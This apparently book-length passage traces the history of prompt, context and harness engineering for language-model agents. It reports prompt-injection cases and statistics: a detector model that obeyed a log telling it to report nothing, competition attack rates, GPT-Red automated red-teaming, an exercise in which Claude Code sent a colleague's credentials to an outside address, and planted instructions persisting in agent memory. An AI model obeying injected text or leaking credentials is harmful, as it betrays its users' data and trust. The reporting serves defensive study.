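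Within a week of naming the attack, Willison raised a further objection under the heading "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI". He argued that a filter that reads the attacker's text can itself be attacked. He gave an example from Marco Buono, who had prompted a model to check a log for injections and report whether it found one. The log included text asking the detector to report nothing, and it reported nothing. A dedicated classifier that can output only "safe" or "unsafe" is probably harder to divert than a general model with a prompt, but it can still misclassify an attack.

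Many early filters also screened for the wrong thing. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison warned against confusing moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, with security, which stops an attack from making it leak private data or trigger a tool. A command to forward last month's invoices contains no offensive words, so a toxicity filter will correctly let it through.

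NVIDIA's researchers called their product "not a perfect solution" and advised against relying on it alone, especially for safety. In their tests, adding moderation rails to ChatGPT's trained refusals protected against jailbreaks better than the refusals alone. Developers have since combined the two approaches. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic rewards Claude during training for spotting and refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages, and runs classifiers over untrusted content as it enters the context window.

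### Resistance to injection in 2025 and 2026

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition to test how well models resist prompt injection. Contestants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, and an attack counted only if the agent both did the harmful thing and concealed it from the user. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, of which about 3% (8,648) succeeded. Every model was compromised at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition and has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

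Attack success rates per attempt make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. The news site The Decoder reports results for repeated attempts on Gray Swan's tests in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figures below for Opus 4.7 come from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and those for the GPT models come from the Astra system card.

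| Model | Gray Swan test | Attacks that succeed on one attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" injections | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection | – | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | – | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | – | 27.0% within 15 |
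| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection | – | 8.5% within 15 |

Because the tests differ, the safest comparisons are between neighbouring versions on the same test. Opus 5's attack success rate was less than half its predecessor's, and GPT-6 Astra's was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Opus 4.5 figures also show that failures cluster. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The actual figure was 63%, presumably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail after a few attempts.

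How often prompt injection succeeds also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. Anthropic's reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% across the settings it tested, according to a comparison by VentureBeat. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios.

OpenAI credits its recent gains to an automated attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (2026). The company trained GPT-Red alongside a set of defending models, rewarding the attacker for each real failure it caused and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. As each side improved, the other's job became harder. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On a copy of the Gray Swan arena, GPT-Red broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.1 with human attackers alone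 would have thought it much safer than it was, a mistake Gwern had warned about with GPT-3.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks, which matter most for agents, succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The indirect figure fell to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to both train and test Astra, so Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% within 15 attempts may be a better guide to how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker. Most ChatGPT users do not get Astra. Paying subscribers use GPT-6 Sol by default, which resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, and others use GPT-6 Luna, which resisted 95.80%, according to Bao (2026), in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

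Written rules still have an effect of their own. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, with instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval, for instance before certain purchases. It tested models with and without the policy in simulated offices full of ambiguous requests and confusingly similar files. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already trained to be more careful, the policy lowered the rate only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and the rate of data leaks barely changed (4.3% without, 4.5% with).

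### Whether training can close the gap

In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI reports that each GPT release has been more robust than the last, and it expects further gains from using more computing power on stronger attackers. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a family of attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals, which addresses the concern that models become safer only by doing less.

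Willison's doubt is about the design of the models, so a better score does not remove it. As long as instructions and data share one stream, a model only tends to resist injected instructions, and an attacker needs just one text that gets through. The companies largely concede this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". PromptArmor, which sells security against such attacks, reports in *FrontierBreach* that attacks in its test scenarios still succeed against every provider's leading models.

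Much of the disagreement is over what counts as closing the gap. A failure rate of one in 500 may be tolerable for an assistant that sorts newsletters, just as banks tolerate some card fraud. It is poor protection for an agent with access to a payroll, because an attacker can send the same poisoned email to 10,000 companies for almost nothing. The evidence so far suggests that training has made attacks much rarer and harder to carry out, but has not separated instructions from data the way a database can.

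Some attacks would also get past a model that ranked instructions perfectly. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one of its steps was to send the colleague's access credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, so Anthropic's classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. The company concluded that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

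## 2023 to 2025: tools, agent loops and context engineering

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so they can't contain last week's prices or a company's latest internal documents. Early on, people who wanted answers based on such facts pasted them into the prompt. By 2023, many developers were writing code to do this.

Their usual method was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Code splits a collection of documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, much as NeMo Guardrails does with its example messages. When a question arrives, the code finds the passages with the most similar vectors and adds them to the prompt. The person who wrote the instructions no longer knows which facts will appear beside them. ToolPilot cites figures from the data company Databricks showing that 60% of applications built on language models used some form of retrieval and 30% used chains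 of several steps.

### ReAct and the tool loop

Retrieval of this kind runs once, before the model answers, but some questions need a second search that depends on what the first one found. In *ReAct* (2022), by Yao and colleagues, the model requested each search itself. The name combines "reason" and "act". Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to alternate between a thought in plain language and an action in a fixed format. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which explains the method for engineers, lists three actions: `search[entity]`, `lookup[string]` and `finish[answer]`.

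Suppose the question is in which country the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born.

1. The model writes a thought, that it must first find the architect, and then the action `search[Sydney Opera House]`.
2. Code recognises the action, fetches text from the Wikipedia article and adds it to the prompt as an observation.
3. The observation names Jørn Utzon. The model writes another thought and the action `search[Jørn Utzon]`.
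4. Code adds text from that article, which gives Copenhagen as the birthplace. The model writes `finish[Denmark]`, and the code stops.

The prompt at step t is c_t, and π(a_t | c_t) is the probability that the model chooses action a_t given that prompt. A thought â_t has no effect outside the model, but it lengthens the prompt to c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t), which changes the probabilities for the next action. An action also returns an observation, which may contain facts the model never learned.

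Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotPotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, and on Fever, a test of fact-checking. ReAct did better than a model that acted without writing thoughts, and about as well as chain-of-thought prompting, which involves no searches. Combining ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting worked best.

The reason for these gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) varied the prompts on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. It concluded that the performance came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, not from mixing thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. This criticism concerns ReAct's prompt, which later agents needed less as developers trained models to call tools. Codex still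 uses the other half of ReAct, in which code carries out the model's request and returns the result.

### An interface designed for a model

For decades, programmers have built editors and search tools for people. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, treated language models as a new kind of user with different needs. They built what they called an agent-computer interface, with special commands for searching a code repository, viewing and editing files, and running tests. Their agent solved 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, far more than earlier systems in which the model could not interact with the code.

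The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), credits SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that a better interface can substantially raise an unchanged model's score. SWE-agent's loop was expensive compared with a single prompt. Yang and colleagues capped each run at $4, enough at the time for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Other builders disagreed about how much of the work to put in code. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training software agents, compares several designs. RepairAgent uses code to control which tools the model has at each stage. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair, and gets competitive results. Mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line harness described earlier, leaves more to the model and gives it only a general command line.

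### Three names for the surrounding code

"Prompt engineering" didn't describe this work well, and people tried several other names. Researchers mostly said "scaffolding", and *SWE-MILE* still used "scaffold" in September 2026. *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) proposed "flow engineering" in its subtitle. In AlphaCodium's fixed flow for competitive-programming problems, the model first reasons about the problem in ordinary language and writes extra tests. Code then runs each attempted solution against the supplied tests and the model's own, and sends failures back for repair. A program now set the order of the steps, which a prompt writer might once have described in a paragraph.

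The term "compound AI systems" followed a month later. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, republished by AIhub, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components. They defined a compound AI system as one that handles a task with multiple interacting parts, such as repeated calls to a model, retrievers or external tools. Their examples included Google's AlphaCode 2, which generates up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filters them.

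That definition is broad enough to include both a chatbot that makes one search and an agent that edits files for an hour. By July 2024, researchers at Princeton were writing "Compound AI systems, or AI agents" as if the two were the same, and "agent" became the more common word.

### What Andrew Ng's 95.1% measured

The most quoted evidence for moving work into code came from Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. On 20 March 2024, he predicted in its newsletter, The Batch, that agent workflows might drive more progress that year than the next generation of models. His letter, *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, named four useful patterns: having a model criticise its own work, giving it tools, having it plan, and dividing work among several agents.

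Ng supported this with results on HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming exercises. On their own, GPT-3.5 got 48.1% right and GPT-4 got 67.0%. Ng wrote that GPT-3.5 reached up to 95.1% when "wrapped in an agent loop". With the right code around it, an older, cheaper model seemed to have overtaken a much stronger one. Lulla and colleagues were still citing the comparison in 2026.

The top figure matches a result in *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024). Its debugger runs a faulty program, records the value of each variable after each block of code, and uses a model, in this case GPT-3.5, to identify which block went wrong. But in the run that scored 95.1%, 91.5% of the programs were already correct before debugging. They came from Reflexion, another agent, which appears to have used GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 debugged programs it had written itself, it scored 82.9%, less than GPT-4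 scored alone.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran the agents five times each with newer versions of both models. They also tested a much simpler "retry" program. Each exercise comes with a few example tests, and the program prompted GPT-4 for a new solution whenever the last one failed them, up to five times.

| Set-up (HumanEval, % correct) | Ng | Zhong and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
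|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 48.1 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4 alone | 67.0 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| GPT-3.5 debugging its own programs | – | 82.9 | 80.2 |
| GPT-3.5 debugging Reflexion's programs | up to 95.1 | 95.1 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4 with simple retries | – | – | 92.0 |

In the rerun, the set-up behind Ng's figure did no better than plain GPT-4. Simple retries beat both, and a version of retrying that made GPT-4's output slightly more random on later attempts reached 93.2%, matching the best elaborate agents. It cost $2.45 for the whole test, compared with $134.50 for LATS, an agent that scored 88.0%. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that planning or reflection caused the gains on HumanEval, though they thought such methods might help on harder problems such as SWE-bench.

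Ng was still right that a loop could help, since a program that retries is also a loop in code. But the evidence supports a narrower claim than his, that it helps to run a program against tests and try again when it fails.

An agent that checks its work with tests depends on how good those tests are. *Reflexion* (2023) describes an agent that writes its own tests, runs its program against them and makes notes on what went wrong before trying again. On the HumanEval programming problems, it scored 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4. On MBPP, a similar collection, it did worse than GPT-4 alone. The agent's tests wrongly passed a faulty program 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP. When a faulty program passes, the agent stops before fixing it.

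### "Context engineering" in June 2025

On 19 June 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, posted that he liked "context engineering" more than "prompt engineering" because it "describes the core skill better". The term spread within about a week, according to the timeline in Moda Labs' *Context Engineering*. Harrison Chase, a co-founder of LangChain, published a definition on 23 June. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, endorsed the term on 25 June and described the work as "the delicate art and science of filling the context window". On 27 June Willison predicted that the term might last.

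None of them invented context engineering. Chase (2025), in *The rise of "context engineering"*, credited Lütke, Ankur Goyal and Walden Yan with recent versions of the idea, and wrote that agent builders had been doing it for a year or two. On the same day, Martin (2025), in *Context Engineering for Agents*, quoted the agent company Cognition, which had already called it "effectively the #1 job of engineers building AI agents".

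Willison's (2026) collection of posts on the subject includes a much earlier use of "context engineering". On 23 January 2023 Riley Goodside, who had demonstrated prompt injection the previous September, divided prompt engineering into "context engineering", which meant selecting and preparing the relevant material for a task, and "prompt programming", which meant writing clear instructions. Earlier uses may exist.

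Goodside treated context engineering as part of prompt engineering, and Chase did the reverse. By 2025 the instructions were often a small share of what the model received. Chase mainly distinguished a static prompt, written for a known input, from a system that assembles a different prompt each time from the developer's instructions, the user's messages, earlier sessions and the output of tools. A person can improve a static prompt by editing its wording, but building such a system requires writing a program that can handle material nobody has seen yet.

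The poor reputation of "prompt engineering" also contributed to the change of name. Karpathy complained that people associated prompts with the short requests they typed every day, and Willison expected people hearing "context engineering" for the first time to guess roughly what it meant.

Some thought this was only a change of label. The writer Drew Breunig quoted two such reactions, "Another marketing term" and a forecast that the skill would last a month, in a talk that argued the opposite (Conffab, *Why “Context Engineering” Matters*, 2025). In his own post on the talk, also titled *Why “Context Engineering” Matters*, Breunig (2025) says he saw the term as the sign of a new field with its own culture and community.

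The sceptics had some reason to be suspicious. LangChain hosted Breunig's talk, and Chase's article ends by explaining how LangChain's products help with context engineering. But the term was still in use in September, when Anthropic published its own guide, which called context engineering "the natural progression of prompt engineering".

### Why a fuller window can lower accuracy

Context windows had grown from GPT-3's 2,048 tokens to 200,000 in some models, but including everything that fits can backfire. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains why. Current language models relate every token in the window to every other, so n tokens produce n² pairs. Going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 raises the number of pairs from 100 million to 10 billion, and the model has to find the few that matter among them.

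Training adds to the difficulty because the data contains more short texts than long ones, so models get less practice at connecting distant passages. Developers can also extend a model to accept longer inputs than it saw in training, but it then tracks the position of each token somewhat less precisely. Anthropic describes the result as a gradual decline, usually called "context rot".

Chroma, a company that makes retrieval software, tested four models from 2025 and found that accuracy fell as the input grew, even on deliberately simple tasks, according to Digital Applied (2026). The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

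*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an experiment on real software problems in which Lewis kept the model and tasks the same and changed only how the harness managed the context. With a tight context window, the change raised the number of problems the agent solved from 43 of 169 (25%) to 72 (43%). It also helped three other models. Some of the gain may come from the agent no longer running out of room, rather than from it being less distracted by a full window, but running out of room and distraction are both reasons for builders to be selective about what they put in the context.

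Excessive length is one of four ways context can go wrong in Breunig's list, as Willison summarises it. In "context distraction", the context grows so long that the model relies too much on it and too little on what it learned in training. "Context confusion" comes from irrelevant material, and "context clash" from pieces that contradict each other. In "context poisoning", an error enters the context and the model keeps referring back to it. For example, an agent that wrongly notes at step 5 that a test has passed may still rely on that note at step 50.

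### Selecting, writing out, compressing and isolating

LangChain's *Context Engineering* (2025) sorts the remedies into four groups. To see how they differ, suppose someone asks a coding agent to change how an online shop calculates tax, and the shop's program has several hundred files.

The agent first has to choose what to read. Vector search can suggest files that resemble the request, but an engineer at the coding company Windsurf told LangChain's readers that it becomes unreliable as a codebase grows. Windsurf therefore combines it with ordinary text search and other methods, then ranks the results. Claude Code mostly waits to load files until it needs them. It starts with the project's context file, searches for a word such as "tax", and opens only the files that look relevant. It can use file and folder names as clues, since `test_utils.py` in a folder of tests probably has a different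 purpose from one with the same name in the core program. Anthropic acknowledges that this is slower than preparing the material in advance, and that a badly guided agent can fill its context window with the results of fruitless searches.

Tool descriptions also take up space in the context window and can confuse the model, especially when two tools overlap. According to LangChain, some researchers tripled models' accuracy at choosing tools by retrieving only the relevant descriptions.

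Writing out means saving information outside the window. The agent might keep a file listing which parts of the tax code it has changed and which tests still fail, and reread it later. Anthropic's research agent saves its plan at the start because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. When Claude played Pokémon, it kept notes that let it resume after its window had been cleared, including a count of 1,234 steps spent training in one area. Some products also keep notes between sessions. This can surprise the user, as when ChatGPT retrieved Willison's location from memory and added it to an image he had requested.

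Compressing context means keeping only the tokens that the task still needs. The gentlest method deletes the raw output of old tool calls, since the agent seldom needs to reread something like a 400-line test log. Compaction goes further and has a model summarise the whole session. Cognition trained a separate model to do this, which suggests that it is hard to do well.

A shorter text doesn't always save tokens, though. Damon McMillan ran 9,649 experiments in which models searched descriptions of databases. Files in TOON, a format designed to use as few tokens as possible, were about 25% smaller than the same data in the common YAML format. But the models were unfamiliar with TOON and searched it inefficiently, so sessions with 500 tables used 138% more tokens than with YAML, and sessions with 10,000 tables used 740% more.

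The last group, isolating, divides information among several windows. The main agent can have a sub-agent find every place where the shop calculates tax. The sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens but return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. Code can also hold large objects outside any model's window. Hugging Face's research agent writes programs that run in a sandbox, where an image can stay in a variable until a later step needs it.

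Martin cites Anthropic's report that its multi-agent research system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, and notes that such systems use up to 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The extra tokens account for much of the gain. When Martin had several agents write the sections of a report, the result was sometimes disjointed because the agents did not communicate. He recommends sub-agents for tasks that can be done independently, such as searching, rather than for work whose parts must fit together.

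### A token budget for one long session

Token counts from an example session show why a builder needs these methods. Suppose the tax agent has a 200,000-token window and compacts at 95% of it, or 190,000 tokens, as Claude Code did in mid-2025. The other numbers are invented but plausible. Each tool call uses 500 tokens for the model's own text and 4,000 for the result.

| In the window | Just before compaction | Just after |
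|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Context file | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The user's request | 2,000 | in the summary |
| 38 tool calls and their results | 171,000 | in the summary |
| Summary | – | 3,000 |
| Five most recently used files | – | 15,000 |
| Total | 191,000 | 36,000 |

The 38th call takes the session over the limit. Compaction then frees 155,000 tokens, enough for about 34 more calls before the harness has to compact again.

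The model processes far more tokens in total than the window holds, because code resends the whole prompt with every call. The first call sends 20,000 tokens and each later call sends 4,500 more than the one before, so 38 calls send 38 × 20,000 + 4,500 × (0 + 1 + … + 37), or about 3.9 million tokens. Providers usually charge less for text they have just processed, but an unneeded result still adds to the cost of every later call.

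The gentler methods would have postponed the compaction. Code could have deleted the oldest 30 results, freeing 120,000 tokens and keeping everything the model had written. If the first 15 calls had gone to finding the tax calculations, a sub-agent could have done that search and returned 1,500 tokens instead of 67,500, leaving room for about 14 more calls.

To compact the history, Claude Code sends it to the model with instructions on what to summarise. According to Anthropic, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant messages and tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. In the example, the summary should record that all tax rates now sit in one table and that the refund test still fails. It can omit the contents of the 20 files that proved irrelevant.

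A summary may leave out a detail that looks minor at the time but matters later. Suppose the user mentions early in the session that old invoices must keep their old tax rates. If the agent has not yet touched invoices, the summary may omit this, and 30 calls later the agent may recalculate them all. In 2026 one user blamed the loss of such an instruction when an agent began deleting an inbox. Anthropic advises builders to test their summarising prompt on long, complicated sessions, first making sure it captures everything relevant and then trimming what is superfluous. Putting such a rule in the project's main context file avoids this risk.

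### Conflicting evidence on context files

A context file thus seems an obvious place for standing guidance, and it became the most visible tool of context engineering in software projects. It is less clear whether it makes agents better at their work. Lulla and colleagues summarise two studies of AGENTS.md and similar files. One found that runs were shorter and used fewer output tokens when AGENTS.md was present. The other found no increase in the share of tasks agents completed, but the cost of running the model rose by more than 20%.

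Both results can be true. A file that lists where the tests are may save the agent some searching without helping it solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Output tokens are also only part of the bill, since the model has to process the input on every call.

The file's length alone is unlikely to explain a 20% increase. In the budget above, the 3,000-token file adds 114,000 tokens over 38 calls, or about 3% of the total. A larger increase probably comes from what the agent does after reading the file. For example, an instruction to run every test after each change adds tool calls even when the task does not need them.

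The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that a longer file makes an agent more successful. Anthropic recommends starting with a minimal prompt and adding instructions only for failures that appear in testing. It also advises against filling a prompt with every exceptional case. But a safety rule, such as one against deleting customer data, may justify the extra tokens even if it never helps the agent finish a task.

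### Deciding what the model may read

In 2021 a prompt writer chose the examples, copied in the facts and could read the whole prompt before sending it. By 2025 the person still wrote the instructions, but code chose which documents, old notes and tool descriptions to include, and a model often wrote the summary that replaced the earlier conversation. The user might see none of the prompts sent in a session of 38 model calls.

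As builders took on more of this work, they also became more responsible for mistakes. Chase argued that agents are usually unreliable because the builder hasn't given the model the right information, instructions and tools. He offered no figures, and his company, LangChain, sells software for this purpose. But if he is even partly right, builders can't fix every failure by waiting for a better model.

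The builder also had to decide what the model may read, which a prompt writer rarely had to do. This decision affects confidentiality as well as accuracy. For example, a company might put all its documents into one collection for an internal assistant. When an employee asks how pay rises work, the search might return a list of colleagues' salaries, because the retrieval code ranks passages by similarity and ignores who is asking. To prevent this, before the search begins, the builder has to filter out documents the employee isn't allowed to open. An instruction in the system prompt to respect privacy comes too late, because the salaries are already in the context window.

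Retrieval also selects passages regardless of who wrote them. Anyone who can add a page to the collection, or publish one on a website the agent searches, can write it to match likely questions and so deliver an indirect prompt injection. Each new source of context gives such attacks another route. An attack can also outlast the session if the agent copies a planted instruction into its memory, because the harness may then load it into later sessions as the agent's own note.

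Compaction can also obscure the labels that OpenAI's instruction ranking depends on, because a summary mixes user text with tool output. Unless the harness tracks where text came from, a sentence from a web page can appear in the summary as if the user had written it.

Even text from permitted sources can lead an agent astray. In Project Vend, an experiment Willison described on the same day he endorsed "context engineering", Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its office. The system prompt told the model to make a profit, but its customers, who were Anthropic employees, sent messages persuading it to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Because the model had to read customers' messages to run the shop, the experimenters put one of their safeguards on its output, and had people review the shop's emails before they reached anyone outside.

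Isolation can limit the harm from material that an agent must read but should not trust. A sub-agent that reads web pages without access to email or files can't leak much on its own, although its summary may still carry a planted instruction back to the main agent. Builders can also use tracing software, such as LangChain's LangSmith, to see exactly what went into each call, but someone has to read the traces to find out why an agent went wrong.

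Guo and colleagues describe context engineering as "fundamentally feedforward", meaning that it improves the input to each step but includes no way to check the output. Even an agent with the right files, the right rules and a perfect summary still needs a separate check on its results.

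## November 2025 to April 2026: harness engineering gets its name

Anthropic's engineers needed such a check when they had Claude build whole web applications. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published on 26 November 2025, describes what went wrong when they gave Claude Opus 4.5 a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai" and ran it in a loop. The job was too big for one context window, so Claude worked in a series of sessions, each starting with no memory of the one before. Anthropic compares this to a project staffed by engineers in shifts who never hear what the previous shift did.

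Compaction did not solve the problem. Claude tended to attempt the entire application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it might find that much of the application already worked and declare the job done.

Anthropic's remedy was to give the first session a different prompt from the rest. In that session, the agent wrote a set-up script, a progress log and a list of features. For the claude.ai clone, it listed more than 200 features, such as letting a user open a new chat and get a response, and marked them all as failing. Anthropic prompted the agent in every later session to make incremental progress and leave the code and log in good order. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, the engineers also added testing tools, which helped the agent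 find bugs that were not obvious from the code alone.

Much of this arrangement was text, namely two prompts, a log and a list. Anthropic called it a harness all the same.

### The noun and the name

Builders already called the code around a model a "harness", but they had no agreed name for the work of improving it. Anthropic's *Agent SDK* documentation from October 2025 mentioned "the agent harness that powers Claude Code". In January 2026 Bolin used "harness" for the loop and execution logic inside Codex, and Schmid (2026), in *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026*, argued that leaderboards could not show whether a model would still be on track after fifty steps.

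Mitchell Hashimoto, who had complained about "blind prompting" in 2023, offered a name on 5 February 2026. *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026) describes six steps by which he came to find coding agents useful, and the fifth is "Engineer the Harness". He wrote that he knew of no "broad industry-accepted term" for this step, that he had "grown to calling this 'harness engineering'", and that he would happily switch if another name existed.

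Hashimoto used the term for the habit of engineering a solution whenever an agent makes a mistake, so that it never makes that mistake again. For simple errors, such as running the wrong command, he adds a line to AGENTS.md. Each line in the file for Ghostty, his terminal program, addresses a bad behaviour he had seen, and he reports that the file almost completely stopped these behaviours. For other errors he writes a tool, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs selected tests, and usually adds a line telling the agent that the tool exists.

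Six days later OpenAI published Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), an account of a product written entirely by Codex. In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026), a memo of 17 February, Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, noted that the article has "harness" in its title but only once in its text, and guessed that the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto.

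Her count is right, and the way the word is used that one time supports her guess. It appears as "Evaluation harnesses", the older, testing sense, in a list of things that Codex agents had written. Lopopolo uses "scaffolding" for the newer sense, the one in the title. OpenAI did not need to take the noun from Hashimoto, though, since Bolin had used it in the newer sense the month before.

Vivek Trivedy of LangChain wrote the definition that spread. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026), published on 10 March, opens with the question "Can Someone Please Define a 'Harness'?" and answers that an agent is a model plus a harness. Böckeler replaced her memo with a longer article on 2 April.

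People soon disagreed about who coined "harness engineering". In April, Osmani (2026) credited Trivedy in *Agent Harness Engineering*. Barbaste and colleagues credit Hashimoto with using the term first, in passing, and Trivedy with defining it. The dates support their version, though Hashimoto's wording suggests that he had been using the phrase for a while and did not think of it as an invention.

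### A million lines and no hand-written code

The engineers in Lopopolo's account followed a rule that no person would write code. They began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex wrote the application, the tests, the documentation and the first AGENTS.md. Five months later the product, which OpenAI does not name, had hundreds of users inside the company and some testers outside it.

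By then the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes that programmers normally review before adding them to a project. Three engineers had driven this work, and the team had since grown to seven. Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

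A million lines across 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, so an engineer who read everything would have faced more than 2,300 lines a day. That volume helps explain why the team handed almost all reviewing to other Codex agents. "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to," Lopopolo writes. Agents often merged their own changes.

Early progress was slow, which Lopopolo blames on Codex's environment rather than the model. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what it lacked and had Codex build that. For example, they ran each proposed change in its own copy of the application and gave Codex access to the browser's developer tools, so it could reproduce a bug on screen, try a fix and check the result. They also gave it access to logs and timings, so that when asked to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds, it could measure the startup time. Single runs sometimes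 lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

The team's experience with context files fits the mixed evidence about them. The team started with one very large AGENTS.md, which took up context needed for the task, went stale, and gave agents no way to tell which rules still applied. The engineers cut it to about 100 lines that mainly point to other documents, and set up programs to check that those documents are current and properly linked.

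Codex also copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Later they wrote down a set of "golden principles" and scheduled Codex agents to look for violations and propose small fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

The account describes in detail how the team worked, but it is weak evidence of how much time the method saves. The one-tenth figure is the team's own estimate. Nobody built the same product for comparison, either by hand or with Codex but without the custom checks, so the saving could have come mainly from the model, the harness or the unusual skill of the three engineers. Lopopolo gives no defect rate and does not say what the agents cost to run. OpenAI also sells Codex, and Böckeler noted its "vested interest" in people believing that AI can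 maintain code.

Böckeler also found no account of how the team verified that the product did what it should. This criticism is a little severe, because Codex tested its fixes in the running application and the engineers checked outcomes, but Lopopolo doesn't report how often those checks were wrong. He also warns readers not to expect the same results without a similar investment, and admits that nobody knows how coherent a codebase like this will stay over years.

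### From a sentence to a check

When agents keep breaking a written rule, OpenAI's team will "promote the rule into code," as Lopopolo puts it. This is the part of the method that other teams can most easily copy. One rule the team enforces this way concerns structured logging, in which a program records events as named fields instead of free text. The code and wording below are invented, but they follow the method.

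1. The rule begins as a line in a context file: "Log events through the shared logger, with named fields. Never log a customer's email address."
2. The agent usually complies. Late in a long session about refunds, though, it writes `console.log("refund failed for " + customer.email)`. The program runs and every test passes.
3. An engineer finds email addresses in the logs and asks the agent to write a lint rule. A linter is a program that inspects code without running it, and this rule reports an error wherever the product's code contains `console.log`.
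4. The engineer words the error message for an agent: `refunds.ts, line 42: console.log is not allowed. Use logger.error("refund_failed", { orderId }). Record the order number, never the email address.`
5. The next time an agent makes the mistake, the harness runs the linter and adds this message to the prompt. The model reads it, replaces the line, and the linter passes.

The sentence in the context file took up space in every call, even when the agent wasn't logging anything. The linter's error message enters the context window only when it is relevant, and it appears right next to the mistake. The linter also checks the entire codebase at once, including parts that no one has looked at for months.

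But the linter enforces only half of the original rule. It can recognise `console.log`, but an agent could still pass an email address to the approved logger without the linter detecting it. The other half still depends on the model following the text in the message. The team could add a check for fields named `email`, but that would miss a field named `contact`.

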